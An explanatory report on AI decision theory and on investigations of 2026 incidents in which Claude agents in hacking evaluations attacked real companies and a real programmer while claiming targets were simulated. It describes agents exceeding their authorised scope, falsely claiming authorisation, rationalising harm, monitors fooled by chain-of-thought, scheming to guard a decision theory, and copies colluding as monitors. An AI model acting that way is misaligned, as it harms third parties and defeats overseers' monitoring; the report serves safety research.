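There are at least four ways a model's views on decision theory or distant civilisations could influence what people decide or what AI agents do. Models advise people who have no settled view of their own. Many copies of one model may face the same choice. Models may do strategy research that people can't easily check. And an AI that helps build its successors may pass its decision theory on to them.

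Chi Nguyen, Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld argued that these possibilities justify work on the subject now in a proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. The proposal attracted about $80,000, according to Nguyen's page on the site.

### The case for acting early

The main risk the proposal raises is that AI will follow CDT, or be bad at decision theory, at a time when its decisions matter. Others might exploit such an AI. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer have published an example in which a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that he predicted she wouldn't buy, and his predictions are right 75% of the time.

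A buyer who follows CDT treats the boxes' contents as fixed. The seller can't have predicted that she would buy both boxes, so at least one of them must be at least 50% likely to hold $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to her, so she buys it for $1. But the seller predicts her choice correctly 75% of the time, so the box she buys holds $0.75 on average, and she loses an average of 25 cents. A buyer who follows EDT expects this loss and buys nothing.

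An AI that repeatedly fell for such offers could lose its resources to whoever made them, even if its values were good. It would also be an easier target than a person, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it to predict its choices. Replacing CDT with simple EDT wouldn't remove the danger, because in XOR Blackmail a follower of simple EDT pays the blackmailer, while a follower of CDT refuses. The proposal allows for this, since it aims for careful thought about decision theory before anyone settles on one.

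The proposal also argues that an AI following CDT would miss chances to cooperate, both with distant civilisations and in ordinary dealings on Earth. Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld expect a benefit even if an AI has bad values, because a cooperative one might help distant civilisations that partly share our values. The benefits on Earth are the stronger reason to fund the work because, unlike this one, they don't depend on the unknown correlations that the rest of ECL relies on.

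The issue is urgent because models' views on decision theory could become locked in. Models could end up favouring CDT without anyone having decided that they should, because most reinforcement learning with several agents rewards it, game theory assumes it, and AI companies may not be paying attention. The proposal suggested training models on prisoner's dilemmas against themselves and checking whether their opinions changed. The Kimi experiment later did this and found that they did. Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld also expected models to stay worse at decision theory than at persuasion or prediction. That now looks less certain, since the best models have almost mastered DTBench's capability questions. But models that understand decision theory could still adopt CDT, as most human decision theorists have.

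### Advice to people without a settled view

Most people know little about decision theory and can consult a chatbot far more easily than an expert. The proposal therefore suggests that early AI systems could shape humanity's long-term views on the subject. People who came to favour CDT might then build and train more AI that favours it.

These views could affect a model's advice even when nobody mentions decision theory. Suppose someone asks whether it is worth queueing to vote. A model that counts only the chance of their vote deciding the election may well say no. It is more likely to say yes if it also counts what their choice indicates about thousands of people who think like them.

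Asking a second model might not help, because models agree with each other on these questions much more than philosophers do. The leading models currently favour one-boxing and functional decision theory, so their advice would lead people away from causal decision theory. The proposal's concern would apply to models' advice only if later training reversed that preference.

Nobody has measured whether talking to a model changes a person's decision theory, or whether such a change affects what the person does. Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years, and it is hard to name anything they do differently as a result. A model's advice would matter most to the few people who make decisions for a whole civilisation, such as whether to send messages to other stars.

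### Many copies, one choice

A language model can give the same bad advice to millions of people at once, whereas a human adviser misleads a few clients. One proposal suggests that a model should ask whether the outcome would be worse "if all instances of me recommend this to their prospective users" than if they all recommended something else.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants sharing one online service. Each can serve its user faster by sending more requests, but if all of them do, the service slows down for everyone. Something similar has already happened to small code-hosting sites, some of which went offline when AI companies competed to crawl them for training data.

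In one game that Willis and colleagues studied, a player's decision theory can determine whether she contributes to a shared pool. In each round, every player either keeps 1 point or contributes it to the pool, which is doubled and divided equally. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back only 2/64 of a point from her own contribution, so a self-interested follower of CDT keeps the point. But if all 64 players are copies that will choose alike, each earns 2 points if they contribute and 1 if they don't, so a follower of EDT contributes.

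Models don't seem to reason this way by default. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. They told each model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions, some from games with added rules to encourage cooperation. In the single-shot games without such rules, the recent models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, in about half of its decisions in three of the games. The average score was 0.072 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

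Under both EDT and FDT, a model can consistently defect in a standard prisoner's dilemma and take one box in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the model is told that the predictor is accurate, but in a standard prisoner's dilemma it has no information about how similar the other player is, and that player is usually a different model. CoopEval's version gives each player 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. These are the twin dilemma's payoffs with a point added to each, so EDT again recommends cooperating only if the other player is more than 75% likely to make the same choice.

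The better test is to tell the model how similar the players are. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* did this with nine models, using scores from 0% to 100% and ten samples per decision:

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | Never at 0%, always at 100% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
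| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Never cooperates |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixed throughout, rising slowly |

The six models in the top row began to cooperate consistently at scores between 60% and 80%. The threshold under EDT depends on what the score means. If a score of X means that the other player makes the same choice with probability X and the opposite choice otherwise, cooperating is better above 75%. Most models that did the calculation instead assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect. With CoopEval's payoffs, cooperating is then worth 2X and defecting 1, so the threshold is 50%.

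The models' written reasoning also resembled EDT. Appeals to superrationality became more common as the similarity score rose, reaching 96% in some cases, while appeals to the players' total welfare were mostly absent. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat even a 100% similar player as a separate decision-maker and defected, as CDT recommends. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol names FDT as its favourite theory, so neither result can be assumed to hold for a whole family of models.

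The cooperators may not have been applying a decision theory carefully. Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the score measured how different the players were, although it carried the same information. A user could presumably exploit such a model by telling it that an unfriendly agent was similar to it.

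Cooperation also became much harder to achieve with more than two players, which is a problem for a route that depends on large numbers of copies. EDT doesn't obviously explain this. In CoopEval's three-player pool game, a player loses half a point by contributing and gains half a point for each other player who contributes. Contributing is worthwhile if it raises each of the two others' chances of contributing by more than 50 percentage points, the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma.

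A model that cooperates well with its copies might still lose its users. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could adopt whichever model and general instruction, selfish or collective, earned other users more. In larger groups, most users ended up with selfish agents and everyone did badly. A similar simulation by Tewolde and colleagues eliminated GPT-4o, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021.

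The outcome depends heavily on the rules. CoopEval's score rose to 0.80 when players could agree on contracts that paid them for cooperating, to 0.70 when they could let a mediator play for them, and to 0.59 when they played repeatedly against the same opponent. With any of these rules, letting the more successful models spread raised the score to at least 0.99. Contracts and mediators also work for followers of CDT, so changing the rules may be a more reliable way to get models to cooperate than changing their decision theory, although civilisations that can't communicate can't use contracts or mediators.

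### Research that people can't easily check

A model's views could also enter its research as unstated assumptions. For example, an AI company might ask a model for a memo on whether two similar AI systems, run by rival companies, would cooperate in a crisis. If the model assumes CDT, it will predict that each system does whatever is best for it given the other's move, but if it assumes EDT, it may predict that they cooperate because they think alike. A reader who doesn't know about the dispute between CDT and EDT could easily miss the assumption.

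Nguyen's team hopes to use models for this kind of research. After getting funding, the team focused on measuring and improving models' conceptual reasoning. It reported that it was close to having a system that could write high-quality comments for LessWrong.

The conversations about Bostrom's paper in *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* suggest one way such research could go wrong. In a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, one was told to be slightly more sympathetic to the cosmic host. It had largely given in to its critic by turns 22 to 24, and by turn 38 it was calling the idea "the last vestige of Bostrom's framework I was clinging to". A researcher who asked this model to develop the case for each side might get a much weaker case for one of them. With only one debate, it's hard to know whether the model was returning to its usual opinions or responding to better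 arguments.

Using several models to check each other helps most when there is something to check against. When Gemini misreported its constitution's credence in the host, Claude and GPT corrected it with exact quotations. In one of the two conversations, Gemini still rejected the correction and accused them of "hallucinating a more comfortable document". Quotations can't correct a model that misjudges what aliens are likely to value, and if the other models share its assumptions, they may not object.

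Reading the model's chain of thought isn't a reliable check either. *Thought Branches* (2025) used resampling to study models that blackmailed someone in a test scenario, and found that their statements about self-preservation had a negligible effect on whether they resorted to blackmail. Better ways of grading conceptual arguments could help, but *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* expresses doubt that anyone yet knows what good reasoning looks like on the most speculative questions.

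This route matters only if people act on the research and human reviewers either miss the assumption or leave the review to similar models. Most practical decisions also depend on many things besides decision theory. Few organisations would act on a flawed memo about other universes, so a flawed memo about rival AI systems is a more plausible danger.

### A decision theory that preserves itself

An AI that designs its successor will judge the possible designs by its own decision theory. For a follower of CDT, the best design isn't always an exact copy. Suppose it builds a successor on Monday that will face Newcomb's problem on Wednesday:

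- If the predictor will study the successor on Tuesday, building a one-boxer causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. CDT recommends building a one-boxer.
- If the predictor made its forecast on Sunday by studying the original AI, nothing that happens on Monday can change what is in the box. CDT recommends building a two-boxer.

Decision theorists call the resulting successor "son-of-CDT". It cooperates with agents that respond to its design, but not with agents whose decisions merely correlate with its own. ECL consists entirely of the second kind of cooperation, so the successor would reject it and build later systems that also reject it. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily change this, because rejecting ECL is not a mistake by the successor's own standards.

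An AI might scheme, meaning that it resists training, usually in secret, so that it can pursue its own goals later. The usual argument is that it would do this to protect its goals. *Decision theory guarding is sufficient for scheming*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how an AI might also scheme to protect its decision theory, if it expects training to give it one that would serve its goals less well. The result could be bad even if the AI's values were good, because the AI might accept acausal deals that humans consider pointless or refuse ones they consider important.

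A reply to the post notes that followers of CDT often want to become more like followers of EDT, for the reason the Tuesday predictor illustrates. They would therefore resist only some changes to their decision theory, including those that matter for ECL. The post predicts that AIs will start guarding their decision theories later in training than their goals, because doing so takes more elaborate reasoning. It says AIs are less likely to guard their decision theories than their goals, but more likely to succeed if they try.

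The evidence for this route is almost entirely theoretical. An AI would need long-term goals, an understanding of how training will change it, and a decision theory stable enough to be worth protecting. Kimi showed little sign of a stable decision theory, since training changed its stated views and mentioning LessWrong could reverse the change.

### Games and measurements inside the model

The cosmic host project went beyond stated choices. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* lists two games, Stag Hunt and Simulation Stakes, meant to test whether constitutions change how models act in strategic situations, but it gives no results for either.

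A stag hunt is a weak test of decision theory. Suppose that hunting stag together earns each player 4 points, hunting stag alone earns 0, and hunting hare always earns 3. A follower of CDT hunts stag if she is more than 75% confident that her partner will. A follower of EDT hunts stag if she would be that confident after learning that she herself will hunt stag. The theories disagree only when learning this would move her confidence across 75%. In CoopEval's stag hunt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to coordinate on the better outcome, so a model can also hunt hare for reasons that have little to do with either theory.

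The project also examined the internal activity of Qwen3-32B, an open model. *Activation Space Viewer* describes a test using 350 decision problems, each with one EDT-style answer and one CDT-style answer. The researcher recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, at ten points in the network. Subtracting the average for the CDT answers from the average for the EDT answers gives a direction, a pattern of activity that distinguishes the two. The distance between the averages grew from 0.4 at the start of the network to 145 near the end, then fell to 9.1 after a final step that rescales the activations. Much of the growth may therefore come from the activations getting larger overall, rather than from a sharper distinction between the answers.

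The result doesn't show which theory Qwen favours. According to the *Activation Projection Explainer*, the answers were written in advance and the model never answered freely. Qwen may only have distinguished between two kinds of text.

Activation steering would be more informative. A researcher adds the direction to the model's activations while it answers and checks whether it one-boxes or chooses the cosmic option more often. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* calls this the strongest test of its claim that decision theory influences the models' choices. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* lists steering experiments on Qwen3-32B but doesn't report the results. A convincing result would also need a comparison with random directions of the same size, since any large disturbance might change the answers.

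### Doubts about intervening

Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the proposal, thought acausal interactions might be too hard to think about for the project to make progress. He also worried that progress might do more harm than good. He donated anyway because he trusted the team to weigh the trade-offs. His concern about harm applies especially to teaching models a particular theory, since the proposers could choose the wrong one. It applies less to measuring what models believe or improving their reasoning, although better reasoners could be better at exploiting others.

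The problem can perhaps wait, because one common plan for AI safety is to make the first very powerful systems corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from humans, and then have them help with the remaining problems. *Decision theory guarding is sufficient for scheming* notes that this plan would also cover decision theory, because a corrigible AI would let humans change its decision theory after better-informed reflection. But the paper adds that this gives the plan one more way to fail, since the AI must start out willing to have its decision theory corrected as well as its values. Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld also think that important acausal interactions could occur before such help is available, though they give little public evidence for that timing and offer their detailed analysis only on request.

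A developer might even want its models to follow CDT. Companies can use one copy of a model to monitor another, and a monitor that follows EDT or FDT might conclude that if it overlooks its copy's misconduct, the copy will do the same for it. The two could then collude without communicating. A monitor that follows CDT would have no such reason to stay silent. More generally, Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that cooperation between AI agents can hurt people outside the deal.

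The proposal acknowledges that training for CDT could make AI systems easier to control, and suggests limiting it to specific systems. A company could then use monitors that follow CDT without also training CDT into the models that advise its users or help design their successors. But the company would have to keep the two kinds of training separate, and the Kimi experiment suggests this could be hard.

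## How have agents acted when they said the world was simulated?

In 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and a real programmer after writing in their chains of thought that the targets were simulated. Researchers have since replayed the agents' decisions many times with edited evidence, which nobody has done for a model's choices about aliens. These replays are some of the best evidence on whether an agent's stated view of its world drives what it does.

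### Two meanings of "simulation"

The agents wrote that engineers had built a practice network with fake companies, fake websites and perhaps a fake copy of the internet. This is much smaller than the simulation in Bostrom's argument, which would contain the whole observable universe, including the engineers. Only the smaller kind gives an agent an excuse for causing harm, because the people in Bostrom's ancestor simulations are conscious and can be hurt.

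An agent can rule out a practice network if it finds something that engineers couldn't have faked. The same finding is little evidence for or against Bostrom's hypothesis, because his simulators could have faked it. An agent makes a mistake if it assumes that engineers could fake as much as those simulators could. Claude Mythos 5 came close to this mistake when it found a number of real internet domains and concluded that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

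The incidents show how agents behave when they have a possible reason to think that nobody will be hurt, and they help show whether that belief leads to the harmful decision or follows from it. They can't show how likely a model thinks it is that the universe is simulated, or whether it would obey a simulator. An agent could be certain that its test is fake and still reject Bostrom's argument, or accept the argument and still treat every website as real.

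### Four break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September, along with a much deeper analysis. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems the agents were allowed to attack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each.

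Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious software package, which it expected the target to install. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the agent used to get into a security company's database. Early on, the agent had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the date was 2026.

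An internal research model of similar ability lost its target when the exercise shut down the machine after 24 hours. It spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) trying to work out whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was on a sealed replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system that it believed was another contestant's target. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

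Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In four runs, it found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. In the most aggressive run, it copied users' data and deleted an account.

In the fourth break-in, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the software running the exercise prevented it from quitting. It then broke into another organisation's system. It never called the environment simulated in its reasoning.

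| Model | What it said about its targets | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | They were simulated | A flat statement that the host was real, or a fresh reminder of the task's limits |
| **Internal research model** | They were on a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Reasoning that began by stating that the company was real, or permission to give up |
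| **Opus 4.7** | They were real but part of the exercise | A clear notice that it had no permission |

The behaviour of the two Opus models shows that an agent can do this kind of harm without believing that its world is fake. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident with an added record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of replays in which the model acted against the company fell only from 69% to 67%. A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut the share to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read data. A more forceful note from the user cut it to zero. In 75% of answers, the model said that it was authorised, but when researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had.

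The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck rather than good judgement. Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of these replays, and never when the researchers swapped in an obviously fictitious company. The researchers also wrote the opening words of its reasoning themselves. The model always stopped when those words asserted that the company was real, 14% of the time when they were neutral, and never when they asserted that the situation was a simulation.

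When this model firmly stated what was real, the statement strongly affected what it did next. The problem was how it reached such statements. When the researchers replaced its mixed evidence with unambiguous signs that the internet was real, it interpreted them correctly and left those targets alone, but it always looked for other targets it could treat as simulated. When the instructions instead allowed it to give up without penalty if the environment had failed, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. Having an impossible task and no accepted way to give up probably contributed as much to the break-in as any view about what was real.

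### What changed Mythos 5's behaviour

Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 had treated 72% of them as part of a simulation and 1% as signs of the real internet, and had ignored the question for the other 27%.

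Part of this gap is justified, because the prompt had said there was no internet access, which gave Mythos 5 a good reason for initial scepticism that the copies didn't have. But enough evidence should overcome even a strong starting belief. If an agent is initially 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each new result is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, then after five independent results the odds are 243 to 99 in favour of the real internet. The results in the run weren't independent, since one very good fake could have produced many of them. But Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

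The researchers then edited the latest results to include signs of a real system and replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The model wrote that the system might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of them, the same as before. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

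An agent that weighed the harm would have become more cautious. In the earlier example of an agent that cares about people, finishing the task earned 10 points and harming real people lost it 100, so the agent should stop once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the people are real. However, the edits may not have changed Mythos 5's considered view much, which would make it less surprising that its actions didn't change either. When the researchers asked at the end of replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might 17% of the time with the realistic edits and 10% without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

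Two other edits did change its actions. The first was a single line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. So the model did avoid targets when it had no room to doubt that they were real, but it seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission to proceed.

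The second was a message from the user reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Its effect faded quickly:

| Model turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| **0** | 90% |
| **1** | 55% |
| **2** | 45% |
| **3** | 40% |
| **No reminder** | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent activity leads it to resume what it was doing. The reminder contained nothing about whether the internet was real, yet it stopped Mythos 5 far more often than signs of realism did. This suggests that a mistaken belief about reality was not the main cause of the attack.

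### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic accepted the models' explanations. It wrote that Claude had believed the systems it found were part of the exercise, and that this was arguably reasonable because the prompt had ruled out internet access. It considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The harness is the software that runs the agent. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal model had decided to stop.

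By September, Anthropic had concluded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of what Claude had said. It reached this conclusion partly because of the replays and partly because Mythos 5's answers changed depending on where researchers paused the transcript to ask whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to its plan, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when it finally published the package. Its acknowledgments declined even though it was collecting more and more evidence that the internet was real.

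The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary answers and 27% of the time when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers challenged it to justify going ahead, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

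Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 said its environment was simulated, the tools' output included signs that the environment was real. The output can contain made-up details, and Anthropic regards this evidence as weak.

None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest. More plausibly, the model was strongly disposed to continue and so accepted poor arguments for continuing. In that case, "this is simulated" was more a rationalisation than the belief that caused the attack. But the claim still mattered, because the model changed course when researchers flatly ruled out a simulation.

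One of Anthropic's monitors for such behaviour, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, because the rationalisation about a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted. It flagged about half when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

METR, an evaluation organisation, agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Its initial agreement with Anthropic, planned for eight weeks, gives it access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Independence matters here because Anthropic has been investigating its own products, and many of its figures come from language models it used to grade other models' answers.

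### A second investigation

Another incident provides a partial check on Anthropic's findings. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills when some of them began acting against people outside the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of the unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no faulty connection this time. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real programmer's project and created fake accounts to pressure the programmer into accepting it. It called the people it was targeting "personas". The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

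Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. In long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took one of these summaries and added up to 16 facts showing that the programmer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the situation. They tested nine different numbers of added facts, with 25 continuations for each.

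After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays with 16 additions. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was added, it attacked in 3 out of 25. These replays are stronger evidence than Anthropic's that the model's stated view wasn't guiding its actions, because here the additions clearly changed its answers. But the model may never have considered the question while it was working. Across the models that attacked, between 11% and 57% of the attacking transcripts contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

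All seven models in the main comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the programmer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

They also catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking that the programmer was simulated. These were some of Mythos 5's:

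- The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so an AI must be running it. This appeared in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers use such assistants.
- The exercise had to be solvable, so the programmer must be part of it (34%). This assumes that attacking the programmer was the intended solution.
- The date was 2026, so the environment must be artificial (12%). It really was 2026, and Anthropic had released the model that June.
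- Independent websites agreed with each other about dates, which was a sign of a very good simulation (1%). If anything, consistency is evidence against a simulation, because a fake is more likely to contain mistakes.

Every bad argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, since carelessness should produce errors in both directions. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the programmer was real, and a model arguing so had plenty of good evidence and less need of bad arguments. But Mythos 5 also made more bad arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

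### Where the habit may come from

Developers train agents largely on fake websites and applications, so an agent unsure whether its surroundings are real has some reason to guess that they aren't. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. In many of these episodes, flaws in the task made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model considered paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, noted that this might be misuse, and went ahead because the environment was "a sandbox anyway".

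Mythos 5 was right that those episodes were simulated. However, Anthropic is concerned that it reasoned from "this is simulated" to "aggressive actions are acceptable", because a model may not be able to tell reliably when it is in a simulation. The behaviour became less common as training went on, so the training doesn't seem to have directly encouraged it.

When Anthropic sorted the cases in which Mythos 5 had argued its way around a rule during training, only 0.5% relied on the idea that the situation wasn't real. The most common argument, at 42.1%, was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, whether or not the evidence supports it. If so, a model could use the simulation argument because it helps finish the task, without having thought about it carefully.

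Anthropic's experiments suggest that training may correct the habit. The company developed deliberately impossible training tasks and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, but now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. A version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better) across 12 test scenarios, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

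### How often do models think they are being tested?

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from ordinary use, and measured how well the models could tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, compared with 0.996 for human reviewers on the agent transcripts.

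All nine models also guessed "test" too often. This bias matters more outside the laboratory, where tests are much rarer. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. If half of its tasks are tests, its suspicions are correct 90% of the time. If only 1 task in 100 is a test, then in every 1,000 tasks it suspects 9 tests and 99 real tasks, so its suspicions are correct only about 8% of the time. An agent that relaxed its standards whenever it suspected a test would then do so mostly on real work.

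Models sometimes mistake ordinary use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model made statements about being in a simulation in 0.76% of the work OpenAI staff gave it.

Training tends to increase evaluation awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn reported that the rate at which one model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one reinforcement learning run. In a smaller run, researchers began by removing the examples that mentioned evaluation, and the rate still rose.

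To see how widespread the behaviour was in newer models, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model might be tempted to attack someone outside the test. They ran each exercise several times for most models and recorded both how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and how often it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated:

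| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 60% | Under 10% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 32% | 89% |
| **Opus 4.8** | 8% | Under 10% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7% | 24% |
| **Opus 5** | 1% | Under 10% |
| **Mythos 5.1** | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| **GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5** | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's behavior is difficult to interpret because it was usually right that the results it saw were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network. Mythos 5 attacked almost twice as often as Astra but rarely said the results were fabricated. It sometimes said that particular websites were simulated, but like every model except Astra, it more often said they were real.

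### Does suspecting a test make agents safer?

How an agent acts seems to depend on what it suspects. It has less reason to hold back if it thinks the people it might harm are fake, and more reason to if it thinks developers are checking whether it behaves well.

Anthropic found some evidence for the first effect when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in 150 simulated runs. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are much higher than in AISI's exercises partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as creating a fake identity. In every run with severe harm, the model had said something was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it said the whole environment was fake, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but said the people were bots or actors. The newer models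 reached such conclusions less often and were less likely to act on them. However, the environment really was simulated, so some of these models may have been reasoning correctly.

Hobbhahn describes experimental evidence for the second effect. When researchers deleted a model's remarks about being evaluated from its reasoning, the model behaved covertly more often, and when they inserted such remarks from other transcripts, it did so less often. This gives some support to the idea that an AI might behave well because it can't rule out being in a test, but the restraint depends on the AI continuing to suspect one.

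The second effect also makes it harder to tell whether newer models have improved. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of Järviniemi and colleagues' exercises, but when they asked about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test in 45% of answers. Later Claude models attacked far less but suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or greater awareness of being tested explains the better behaviour. Anthropic found that extra training tasks reduced biased reasoning, which supports the training explanation, but a model might have recognised the simulations in that experiment too.

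Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take harmful behaviour seriously even when the model says that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 also said that real companies and a real programmer were simulated. A tester who excuses harmful behaviour because the model really was in a simulation could therefore miss behaviour that later causes harm.

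## How stable and coherent are the answers?

Mythos 5's answers about whether its targets were real changed depending on when researchers asked and who would supposedly read the reply. Investigators could compare those answers with the facts, but nobody can do that for answers about unseen aliens or simulators. For these, researchers can only check whether the answers are stable and coherent.

An answer is stable if it stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the question or reordering the options. A set of answers is coherent if they could all belong to one consistent view. A model's answers can have either property without the other. A model that always gives a 20% chance that we are simulated and a 60% chance that we aren't is stable but incoherent, because the two should add up to 100%. If a model defends CDT throughout one conversation and EDT throughout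 the next, its answers are coherent within each conversation but unstable.

### A bet that always loses

Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that an alien civilisation is within reach of Earth and, in a separate conversation, a 30% chance that a hostile one is. These answers are inconsistent because the first probability already includes hostile civilisations, so the second can't be higher.

Someone who treats these probabilities as prices can profit from the mistake. The model should be willing to pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if a hostile civilisation is within reach. It should also be willing to sell, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if any civilisation is. After both trades, it loses money whatever is out there:

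| Within reach of Earth | Ticket the model bought | Ticket the model sold | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No civilisation** | −$30 | +$20 | −$10 |
| **Only friendly civilisations** | −$30 | −$80 | −$110 |
| **A hostile civilisation** | +$70 | −$80 | −$10 |

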